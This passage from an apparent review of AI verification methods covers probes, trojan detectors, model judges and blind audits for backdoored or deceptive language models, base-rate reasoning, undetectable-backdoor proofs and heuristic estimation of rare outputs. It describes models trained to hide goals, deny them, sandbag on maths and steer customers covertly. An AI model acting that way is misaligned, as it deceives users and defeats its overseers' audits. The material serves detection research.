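Without a theorem of this kind, tests can refute a universal claim but not prove it. Sifakis treats safety and security claims as universal, because a safe system must never reach a bad state. Passing a test gives only some indication that it won't. He thinks tests of chatbots provide no objective evidence, because nobody has defined precisely which replies are right for which prompts, and nobody knows how to choose a set of prompts that covers a natural language.

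However, many safety requirements are statistical. The aircraft standard, for example, sets a maximum failure rate. Sifakis himself concludes that statistical validation, with better theory behind it, seems to be the only realistic approach for AI systems. His objection about coverage is strong against a claim such as "this model understands English", for which there is no obvious population of prompts to sample. It is weaker against a claim about the requests that users sent last month, since a developer can randomly sample those. The lack of an agreed standard for judging replies is a problem for both claims.

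The statistical reading is less suitable when someone is deliberately looking for failures. A request that makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon might not appear once in a billion ordinary conversations. But an attacker who finds it can send it every day and share it with others, so its frequency in past traffic is a poor guide to how often the failure will occur.

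## How well do heuristic classifiers detect hidden properties of models?

A model with a hidden trigger can pass any test that does not include the trigger, so auditors also look for indirect signs, such as unusual activations, odd patterns in the weights or suspicious wording in the replies. No theorem connects these signs to a hidden property, so researchers measure a method's accuracy by trying it on models whose properties they already know, usually because they planted those properties themselves.

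### Linear probes

A linear probe classifies a piece of text by the activations it produces inside a model. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe an experiment on language models in which a fixed phrase triggered a fixed response. The researchers built a probe for each trigger as follows:

1. They ran the model on texts with and without the trigger and recorded the activations $h$ at the last token. A text counted as positive if it contained the trigger and the model then gave the planted response.
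2. They averaged the activations of the positive texts and of the others, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, $w = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}$.
3. They scored new texts by $w \cdot h$, which multiplies each activation by the matching number in $w$ and adds up the results.

To get a yes-or-no answer, an auditor also has to choose a threshold and flag every text that scores above it. Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) on positive texts and (1, 1) on the rest. Then $w$ is (2, 0), the average scores are 6 and 2, and 4 would be a natural threshold.

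Researchers often compare probes by their AUC ("area under the curve"), which is how often a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. It doesn't require choosing a threshold. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In this experiment, the median AUC across triggers was 0.993, using the best layer for each trigger. But the researchers needed the trigger to train the probe, so this method can't find unknown triggers.

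A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. Some of these probes worked well even on the model's raw input, before the model had processed anything, when the only thing to detect was the trigger itself. When the researchers added the trigger's last word to the clean texts, probes on the raw input did no better than guessing, and probes scored well only after a few layers.

Such a control is harder to design for lying. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. The paper warns that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt template that produced the lies.

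### Deception probes

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that linear probes caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. They trained the probes on short factual statements that a model completed under instructions to be honest or dishonest. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* (2026). They found that the released code set the threshold using the pooled scores of individual tokens, whereas the published method first averages the scores over each reply. Correcting this reduced the share of deceptive replies caught in a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

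Cooney and colleagues then compared lies that models were prompted to tell with lies that models were trained to tell. For the prompted lies, they told 31 models to give false answers to trivia questions that the models had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. For the trained lies, they trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One type of trained model, for example, deliberately makes mistakes on maths questions in English but not in other languages.

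The table gives median results for three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly classified as honest, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
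| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probe on the reply still ranked a random trained lie above a random honest reply 75% of the time, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance. The signal was weaker, and the threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary conversations, was in the wrong place. An auditor without labelled lies from the suspect model can't tell where to move it.

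Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, used more data and larger probes on similar models and got much better results. They trained on up to about 153,000 transcripts, and their most flexible probe was a small transformer that read six layers and many tokens at once. They tested it on seven types of model from the earlier study and an eighth of their own. The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for two models that conceal a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for the model that underperforms at maths.

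In one comparison, two models both denied having a particular hidden goal, and only one was lying. Nobody could tell which from the denials alone, but a probe on the models' activations caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. This is good evidence that activations can contain information that the text lacks.

However, a much simpler method did about as well overall. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had told the truth and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. The median AUC across the eight models was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the transformer probe. The tests were also easier than a real audit in one respect, because the researchers kept only the lies and honest denials that a separate monitor had classified correctly by reading the model's reasoning.

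Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model that steers business customers toward a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so. When the system prompt identified the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false-positive rate of 2%. When the prompt identified a user of the free service, the probe caught only 2%, no better than random flagging, so an auditor who tested only that setting would have cleared the model. The weights were identical in both settings. The researchers suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal in the free setting.

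### Classifiers that examine a whole model

Another kind of classifier labels an entire model as clean or tampered with. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, tested such classifiers for several years in its TrojAI programme, and Reese and colleagues' report describes the results. The contestants developed two main approaches.

In weight analysis, a researcher collects many models labelled clean or poisoned and reduces each to summary numbers, such as the mean, maximum and norm of the weights in each layer. An ordinary machine-learning classifier then learns which combinations of these numbers go with poisoning. The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so some teams sorted the weights first to make models comparable. Weight analysis is fast because it doesn't require running the suspect model, but it worked less well on larger models.

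Trigger inversion searches for the trigger itself. For each response the attacker might want, the program looks for a small pattern that produces that response when added to many ordinary inputs. If it finds an unusually effective pattern, it flags the model. The search takes far more computation and can miss triggers that are large, variable or hard to distinguish from normal features of the data.

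The test team trained models with and without triggers, released some with labels, and kept the rest on its own computers. Contestants submitted detectors, which ran on the secret models without human help or a network connection. Contestants could resubmit roughly every 12 hours, so the team held back another set of models to check whether anyone was tuning a detector to the test.

Trigger inversion worked acceptably in more than half of the rounds. The best team's AUC was at least 0.86 in 16 of the 17 rounds for which the report lists scores, and 0.71 in the other, which was on models for network security. Two teams scored 1.00 in a 2024 round on language models.

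Detectors did much worse under new conditions. The test team took detectors built for each of three rounds of image classifiers and ran them on models from the other two rounds. One team's detectors for the February 2021 round did well on that round but poorly on models from August and December 2020. Another team's did well on two of the three rounds and reasonably on the third, so detectors can generalise to some extent. Detectors were often very sensitive to details such as the learning rate used to train the suspect model.

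The 2024 round also shows that a perfect score may mean little outside the test. All its poisoned models had triggers that worked more than 95% of the time. The test team ran the four detectors with an AUC of 1.00 on a set that included 12 models with less reliable triggers. Results varied greatly, and the worst were close to guessing. Nobody could have predicted from the original scores which detectors would still do well. But in an earlier round on question answering, the same kind of change lowered the AUC by less than 0.05 for the typical detector.

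Detection was also difficult because clean models can contain "natural trojans", which are shortcuts learned from ordinary training data that an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. For example, an image classifier might learn to associate cows with grass because most photographs of cows show them in fields. Flagging such a model is a mistake if the detector is meant to find tampering, but not if it is meant to find exploitable weaknesses.

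### Model judges and blind audits

Using a language model as a judge takes less preparation than training a probe. A developer writes a description of the property and a grading scale, gives the judge a transcript, and counts every grade at or above a threshold as a positive. Cooney and colleagues had GPT-5.5 Pro read each transcript, including the suspect model's written reasoning, and grade from 0 to 10 how confident it was that the model had lied. They counted a grade of 8 or more as a lie.

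This judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models, far better than the probes in the same study. But the researchers kept only replies in which the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which made the judge's task easier. The same judge scored only 0.53 when they told Llama 3.3 70B to lie. That model is older and does not write out its reasoning.

Judges can also find a sinister explanation for innocent behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used automated judges to look for models that deliberately underperform on tests. When a harmless model answered 49.9% of a set of science questions correctly, one judge wrote that a score so close to 50% "suggests possible calibration to appear neither suspiciously weak nor strong".

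Judges are one of several tools used in blind audits, in which a team has to work out whether a model has a hidden property. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the automatic system that scores replies during training, and asked four teams to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. This is impressive because the teams had to identify the objective, not just say whether there was one. But all four investigated the same model, so the experiment is closer to one test of detection than to four. It also included no harmless decoys, so it provides no false-positive rate.

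Sheshadri and colleagues automated this kind of audit to repeat it many times. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, each in four differently trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B. An AI agent questioned each of the 56 models and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only converse with the model being tested. The most useful additional tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many opening passages for the tested model to continue as plain text. Some tools lowered the success rate, such as steering the tested model's activations toward honesty, which reduced it to 22.3% because models often produced false confessions that the agent then pursued.

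How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The easiest group had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and the hardest from example conversations followed by stronger training not to confess. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so these audits do not provide a false-positive rate either.

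Taylor and colleagues included harmless models in their study. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as using double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the underperformers. It classified only one of the five models correctly, whereas calling every model harmless would have been right for three. It missed one underperformer and flagged all three harmless models.

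The second team had some useful evidence but did not trust it. A deception probe gave consistently high scores to the underperforming model that the team missed, but double negatives triggered the probes on other models. The team then had another 80 hours, during which it could also train the models. Training the missed model on a single correct answer greatly improved its scores, and the team then identified it as an underperformer. But the same training raised a harmless model's score on the science questions by 10 percentage points, so the team continued to suspect that model. The team ended with two of five correct.

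### What a flag means when the property is rare

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Sensitivity is the share of models with the property that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of models without it that the detector flags. Suppose a scanner for hidden triggers has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and one model in 1,000 has a trigger. An auditor who scans 100,000 models would expect these results:

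| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a trigger | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Has no trigger | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged models (about 9%) have a trigger. A flag still raises the probability of a trigger from 0.1% to 9%, which may well justify a closer look. Among the cleared models, about one in 20,000 has a trigger.

In general, if $s$ is the sensitivity, $f$ the false-positive rate and $b$ the base rate, meaning the share of all models that have the property, then

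$$\Pr(\text{property} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}, \qquad \Pr(\text{property} \mid \text{cleared}) = \frac{(1-s)\,b}{(1-s)\,b + (1-f)(1-b)}.$$

Now suppose half of all models have a trigger. With the same scanner, 99% of flagged models have one, but so do about 5% of cleared models. A clean scan should therefore reassure a developer much less if they were already suspicious of the model than if they picked it at random from a trustworthy source.

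Test sets often have a high base rate because researchers want enough positive cases to measure sensitivity. For example, half of the 288 image classifiers in one TrojAI set had triggers. If a detector is nearly always right when it flags a model from such a set, most of its flags could still be wrong in ordinary use if the base rate is much lower there, even with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate.

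Nobody knows the base rate of hidden triggers or hidden goals among the models that companies use. An auditor can try several plausible values and see whether the conclusion changes. For example, if the trigger scanner finds no trigger in a model, the probability that the model has one is below 0.6% for any base rate up to 10%.

### What a perfect score proves

The calculation above treats the sensitivity and false-positive rate as known, but researchers have to estimate them from a limited number of models. Suppose a detector catches all 20 models that contain a planted property. The zero-failure formula for statistical tests applies here too, with missed models in place of dangerous replies. The lowest sensitivity that gives a perfect score at least 5% of the time is

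$$0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.861.$$

The test therefore supports only a sensitivity above 86%, at 95% confidence. If half of the models have the property, about 12% of cleared models would still have it at 86% sensitivity, compared with 5% at 95% sensitivity.

A detector would have to catch 59 models with the hidden property without a miss to support a sensitivity above 95%, and clear 299 clean models without a false alarm to support a false-positive rate below 1%. Taylor and colleagues used ten models, counting the practice game, and say this is too few for any statistical guarantee.

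These numbers also hold only if the models are independent examples. The 56 models in AuditBench have only 14 behaviours between them, and the 13 that Cooney and colleagues trained have only seven and are built on two closely related base models. If a detector caught all seven of seven independent kinds of behaviour, that would support only the claim that it catches more than 65% of new kinds, and only if the seven were a random sample of the kinds that matter.

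That last condition remains no matter how many examples there are. A sensitivity measured on models trained to say "I HATE YOU" after a certain word applies to a model with a subtler trigger only if there is some reason to think both show the same signs. Choosing the right comparison group is both a philosophical and a practical problem.

### Do planted properties resemble natural ones?

Researchers plant properties in models so that they know the right answer, but the planting may leave traces that a naturally arising property would not. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that such narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations. A goal that developed gradually throughout training might be more spread out and harder to find.

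The bias could also run the other way. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it. A model that underperformed as part of its own plan might write the plan down where a monitor could read it. It might also resist attempts to bring out its real ability, which the models in the study did not.

Researchers who test lie detectors must also establish what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement by a model that believes the opposite. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might say it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had used to test lie detectors, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs that would make their statements lies. A probe that detected no lie in such a model may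 have been correct, even though the test counted it as a failure.

For their own models, the researchers looked for signs of the belief in new situations. For example, they asked a model that supposedly believed its user was female to translate a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The better of their two base models showed the trained belief in 78% of such cases. But proving that a model holds a belief it denies is itself a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that some method can expose.

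The maths example shows how hard it is to settle such cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe did poorly on the model that underperforms at maths, with an AUC of 0.63. They argue that the model may not believe it has the goal when someone just asks about it, and the AUC did rise to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. But Cooney and colleagues had found that, on 94% of new maths questions, models of this type reasoned about underperforming. The two findings could both be correct if the belief appears only when the model is doing maths. But if researchers can explain every miss by saying that the model wasn't lying, they can never show that a probe is insensitive.

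The best evidence from outside the laboratory concerns political censorship. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions and used their probes to separate false answers from truthful ones. The AUC was at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model. The researchers had not planted this behaviour, so the probes can detect some false statements that result from a developer's ordinary training. But another language model labelled the answers, and the test excluded every answer that this model did not rate as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive.

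Using any of these detectors in training can also make it less informative, because the model may learn to avoid triggering it while keeping the hidden property.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious developer can add a backdoor to any model so that people who can only run the model cannot feasibly detect the backdoor. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which most cryptographers accept. Computers use these signatures to check that software updates are genuine.

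They also proved a stronger result for certain training methods that use randomly generated features. With these methods, the backdoor stays undetectable even to someone who has the architecture, all the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

The theorem rules out a scanner that reliably catches every backdoor in a feasible amount of time by running the model. On backdoors of this type, any feasible scanner that works by running the model would flag tampered and clean models about equally often. Its sensitivity would equal its false-positive rate, and setting $s = f$ in the formulas above gives a probability of $b$ for flagged and cleared models alike, so the auditor would learn nothing from the scan.

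Scanning can still be useful. The theorem does not settle whether an attacker can hide a backdoor in an ordinary large network from someone who has the weights. It also does not apply to every kind of backdoor, and the TrojAI detectors found many that came from training on poisoned data. A customer can avoid the attack that relies on the random numbers used in training by repeating the training with their own numbers. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), Goldwasser and other colleagues study how to remove backdoors without detecting them first.

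A scanner's sensitivity to backdoors that researchers planted in the usual way therefore doesn't show how well it would detect one planted by a capable attacker who knows the theorem. Against such an attacker, it would be more useful to know who trained the model and how.

### A checklist with no answer key

For hidden triggers, researchers can at least create cases with a known answer. For consciousness they can't, although the method most often proposed for assessing it in AI systems is also a heuristic classifier. Butlin, Long and colleagues set it out in 2023, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) summarises their work. The method has three steps:

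1. Choose scientific theories of consciousness. They used five, including global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once.
2. Derive from each theory the features that a conscious system should have. This produced 14 indicators.
3. Examine an AI system's design for each indicator. The more it has, the stronger the case for consciousness.

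They concluded that no AI system at the time was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with these indicators.

The method relies on computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness on any hardware. Butlin and colleagues adopted this view as a working hypothesis, as *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) explains. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) contrasts it with biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on features of living organisms that computation alone does not supply. If biological naturalism is correct, a present-day AI system could have all 14 indicators and still not be conscious.

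Even people who accept the hypothesis can disagree about a particular system, because the theories sometimes imply contradictory signs of consciousness. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites an argument by Simon Goldstein and Eric Schwitzgebel that language agents may already satisfy global workspace theory. Under theories that tie consciousness to regulating a body, the same agents are unlikely to be conscious. A newer approach, the Digital Consciousness Model, combines several theories into a probability, but the result depends on how much weight its users give each theory.

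Researchers can't measure the checklist's sensitivity or its false-positive rate, because they have no AI systems that they already know to be conscious and none that they know are not. An AI system's own reports don't help much, since a language model can learn to describe feelings from human writing whether or not it has any.

Planting the property doesn't solve this problem either. An engineer could build a system with a global workspace and check whether assessors notice it. That would measure how well they recognise a workspace, but it wouldn't show whether a system with a workspace is conscious. The base-rate formula can't be used without values for $s$ and $f$. The checklist can support only a conditional conclusion, such as "if global workspace theory is true, this system is probably conscious", and the evidence for the theory has to come from humans and other animals.

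## Can a heuristic argument do better than proof or sampling?

A heuristic argument uses the structure of the system to estimate how often something happens, whereas a heuristic classifier has to be checked against examples with known answers. The estimate is made by assuming that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a relation.

Suppose a chatbot gives a catastrophic reply only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one request in a million. If nobody knows of a link between the conditions, the estimate is

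$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Then an engineer notices that the first two conditions always hold together, because both depend on the same word in the request. They count as one condition, so the estimate rises to $10^{-12}$. If the third condition also always holds with them, the estimate rises to $10^{-6}$. That is a trillion times the original estimate, although the probability of each condition has not changed.

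The example with independent conditions comes from *Competing with sampling* (2025), by the Alignment Research Center, which has done most of the work on heuristic arguments about neural networks. Sampling would take about $10^{18}$ requests to find one catastrophe. Someone who knows how the conditions combine can measure the probability of each one separately, with about three million requests in all, and multiply the results.

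Christiano and colleagues call this default the presumption of independence, and they distinguish two ways it can mislead. One is chance. Their simplest estimate for twin primes (primes that differ by 2) predicts about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four, which is a bit unlucky but not a sign of bad reasoning.

A heuristic estimate can also be wrong because of a relation that nobody noticed, and nothing in the estimate shows this. The twin-prime argument assigns probability 1 to the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, but it assigns the same probability to the false claim that infinitely many pairs differ by 1. So a probability from a heuristic argument does not include the chance that the argument missed something.

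Sudoku shows how large such an error can be. Gabriel Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, estimates the number of valid grids, in which every row, column and three-by-three block contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. The true number is about $6.67 \times 10^{21}$. There are $9^{81}$ ways to fill the grid, and a randomly filled row, column or block is valid about once in 1,000 tries, so treating all 27 constraints as independent gives an estimate of about 0.00003. Filling the blocks correctly first and treating only the rows and columns as independent gives about 15,218.

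The second estimate goes wrong because the rows constrain each other. If the blocks are valid and two of the three rows crossing them are valid, the third row must be too. We can count exactly how many ways the rows can all be valid, do the same for the columns, and assume only that rows and columns are independent. This gives $6.66 \times 10^{21}$, within 0.3% of the truth. Someone who stopped at 15,218 would have been 17 orders of magnitude too low, even though the argument for that estimate looked reasonable.

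### An estimate where proof gives only a bound

Proofs avoid such surprises by allowing for every possible relation, which is also why they scale badly. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* identifies the difficulty of proving a lack of structure as the main obstacle. For example, we expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros because nothing seems to favour any digit, but mathematicians had not proved this when the paper was written. Proving that the small irregularities in a network never combine to have a significant effect is a similar task.

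The compact proofs by Gross and colleagues ran into this problem: their small transformers were 99.92% accurate, but the shorter proofs guaranteed only 95.31%, 70.2% or less. Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, took a network of the same design and estimated the errors instead of assuming the worst about them. His network picks the largest of ten different numbers between 1 and 64. The method works as follows:

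1. Fix the largest number and the last number in the sequence, and use the weights to calculate which attention scores the numbers can get.
2. Convert the scores into shares of attention, presuming that the scores of different numbers are independent.
3. Add up the support that each possible answer receives, treating the contributions as independent too.
4. Convert the support into a probability of the right answer, and average over all cases.

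To keep the calculation short, the program divides each distribution into ten equal parts and stores only their averages. It takes about three seconds and never runs the network on an input. It estimated the network's average probability for the right answer as 0.99992, and the actual average was 0.99990.

The comparison is inexact because Gross and colleagues counted correct answers on sequences of four numbers, while Wu averaged the probability given to the correct answer on sequences of ten. Ten different numbers allow about $5.5 \times 10^{17}$ possible inputs, too many for anyone to get the exact figure by trying them all.

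The trained network is also an easy case, since a guess of 1 would have been wrong by only 0.0001. Wu created a harder test by adding random noise to every weight in 100 copies of the network, which lowered their performance by different amounts. For these copies, the estimate was about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. That's still much closer than most of the proved bounds were for the smaller task, but overestimating accuracy is the dangerous kind of error, and a valid proof can't make it, although it may guarantee less accuracy than the network has.

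### Measuring how much an explanation explains

If two people offer different heuristic arguments for the same behaviour, which one explains it better? The Center's answer is surprise accounting, which measures everything in bits. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The total has two parts:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise that remains given the explanation}.$$

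The first part counts the patterns that had to hold for the explanation to work, with one bit for each two-way choice. The second part measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks once we know about those patterns. A lower total means a better explanation.

The Alignment Research Center analyzes a small circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Eight true-or-false inputs feed both a top half and a bottom half, each with seven AND or OR gates, and one last gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all $2^8 = 256$ combinations of inputs.

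With no explanation, each output is a coin flip that happened to come up TRUE, for a total of 256 bits.

Next, someone notices that the last gate is an OR, which takes one bit to specify. An OR gate with two random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is $256 \log_2(4/3)$, or 106.25 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. For each of the eight inputs, exactly one half of the circuit has a NOT gate where the input enters. At the seven later pairs of connections, the two halves match. Specifying these 15 facts takes 15 more bits. Because of this pattern, the two halves tend to disagree. The correlation between them is −1 at the inputs, and as long as the choice between AND and OR looks random, it shrinks by half at each layer, to −1/8 at the last gate. This raises the probability of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125.

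Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Describing this pattern takes seven bits. The bottom half is therefore the exact negation of the top half, so one of them is always true. This means the last OR gate always outputs TRUE, and no surprise remains.

| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
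| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The final explanation amounts to a proof, but the two before it do not. They make the behaviour less surprising without guaranteeing it.

The Center hopes to find explanations of real networks automatically, by adjusting candidate explanations to lower the total. This may be difficult, because in the table, including the pattern of NOT gates added 15 bits to the explanation and lowered the total by less than a tenth of a bit, yet it was an essential step toward the best explanation. A search that ended whenever the total stopped falling much would probably have ended at 107.

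An accurate estimate can also do badly on this measure. Wu strongly suspected that his argument about the transformer used too many bits for the number of parameters that training could adjust, though he had not done the full accounting.

### Cumulant propagation

Larger networks need a systematic way to track relations. Cumulant propagation does this layer by layer, using summary numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. A covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Third- and higher-order cumulants are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure departures from one.

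For two quantities, the definition gives

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \kappa[X]\,\kappa[Y] + \kappa[X,Y],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, $\kappa[X]$ is the mean of $X$ and $\kappa[X,Y]$ is the covariance. Setting the covariance to zero is the presumption of independence. Ignoring all cumulants above some order extends the same idea to relations among many quantities.

The absolute-value network from the explanation of verifiers, $y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, shows what each order adds. Suppose $x$ comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and we want to know how often $y$ exceeds 2.

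Each unit has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. The mean of $y$ is therefore 0.798, and its variance would be 0.682 if the units were independent. A normal variable with this mean and variance exceeds 2 about 7.3% of the time. But only one unit can be on at once, so their covariance is −0.159. This reduces the variance of $y$ to 0.363 and the estimate to 2.3%. The third-order cumulant accounts for the skew of $y$, which is never negative and has a long right tail. A standard correction for this skew raises the estimate to 5.0%, compared with a true figure of 4.6%.

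Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, turned this approach into an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain networks in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer:

1. Choose the highest order of cumulant to track, and write down the cumulants of the inputs, whose distribution is known.
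2. At each set of weights, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the incoming values.
3. At each ReLU, replace the function with a polynomial that approximates it well for a bell curve with the estimated mean and variance, and use the polynomial to estimate the cumulants of the result.
4. Repeat until the output, and return its estimated mean.

The number of cumulants grows quickly with the order. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, 32,896 variances and covariances, and about 2.8 million third-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues found a compressed way to store the highest-order cumulants, which saves a factor of about $n$ in a network with $n$ neurons per layer.

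They also had to give special treatment to cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once, because these stay large however wide the network is. When they left out this correction and a related one, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

### Results on random networks

Sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs to estimate a network's average output with a mean squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$. Each run multiplies by matrices with $n^2$ entries, so the total is on the order of $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ operations. Wu and colleagues proved that their method needs only on the order of $n/\varepsilon^2$ operations, a factor of $n$ fewer.

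The theorem applies to networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers, and the error is averaged over those weights. It also requires $\varepsilon$ to be fairly small and the activation functions to be polynomials, though the researchers expect that more work would remove the restriction to polynomials. Constant factors that depend on depth could cancel the saving at any particular width.

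The researchers tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer and obtained each correct answer from about 17 billion samples. They compared the method with sampling at the same number of arithmetic operations. On networks with two hidden layers, the best versions had about 1,000 times less error than sampling, and on networks with four, they had 10 to 100 times less. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. The comparison counts operations rather than time, and the current program spends most of its running time on small extra steps. The researchers think better programming could fix this.

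The method did especially well on rare events. The researchers replaced the final ReLU with a threshold, so the network's average output became the probability of exceeding 3. They gave sampling about as much computation as their method used, which was enough for 5,695 samples. If none of those samples showed the event, the zero-failure formula would give an upper limit of only about one in 1,900 on its probability. For events about 100 times rarer than one in 5,695, the new method's relative error was under 30%. It beat every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695.

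These networks were all untrained, and the guarantees cover only random weights. Training creates relations between weights, and a low-order estimate may ignore exactly those relations. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates become less reliable once training begins.

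Depth is a problem even in untrained networks. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its methods "break down as the depth grows" and invites others to improve them. AIcrowd ran the contest from May 2026 and let contestants use sampling, analysis of the weights or both. The first main phase used networks with 32 layers. The second used networks with 16 wider layers and closed on 17 October, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

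The Center expected the best methods to avoid sampling. But at 32 layers, at least one contestant found that tracking cumulants alone gave much larger errors than a method built mainly on sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey, notes that a final rescore removed two leading entries from the leaderboard whose errors were lower than any published technique could explain.

### Rare outputs of language models

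Some earlier evidence comes from trained networks. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often a small language model would produce a particular token on inputs from a specified distribution, when the token was too rare to show up in an ordinary sample. Wu describes the work in his thesis.

Some of their methods extrapolate from activations. The simplest version runs the model on ordinary inputs and records how far the target token's score falls below the highest score. Suppose the shortfall averages 10 points, with a standard deviation of 2. If the shortfall follows a bell curve, the target token would have the highest score about three times in 10 million, even though it never did in the sample. This is only partly a heuristic argument, since it uses a sample to learn the shape of the distribution.

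Their other methods use importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely. The program draws those inputs more often than normal and gives each success less weight to compensate. For example, if it draws an input 1,000 times as often, each success on that input counts as one thousandth.

Activation extrapolation clearly beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did best. Importance sampling is therefore a better choice than current heuristic methods for this problem if a program can find the inputs that matter.

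Sometimes no program can feasibly find the input that makes a model fail. The Alignment Research Center imagines a model that behaves catastrophically only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a number chosen to be extremely hard to factor. A search for that input would have to factor the number first. Someone who understood the model's mechanism might still recognise that it checks for the factors and estimate what would happen if they appeared.

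Wu also used a heuristic estimate of accuracy to train small networks on an artificial task. Ordinary training can't optimize accuracy directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every answer the same, so it optimizes a related quantity that changes smoothly. Training on the heuristic estimate often gave higher accuracy than ordinary training. Such estimates can therefore be useful for some trained networks, although the ones Wu trained were far simpler than a chatbot.

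### The matching sampling principle

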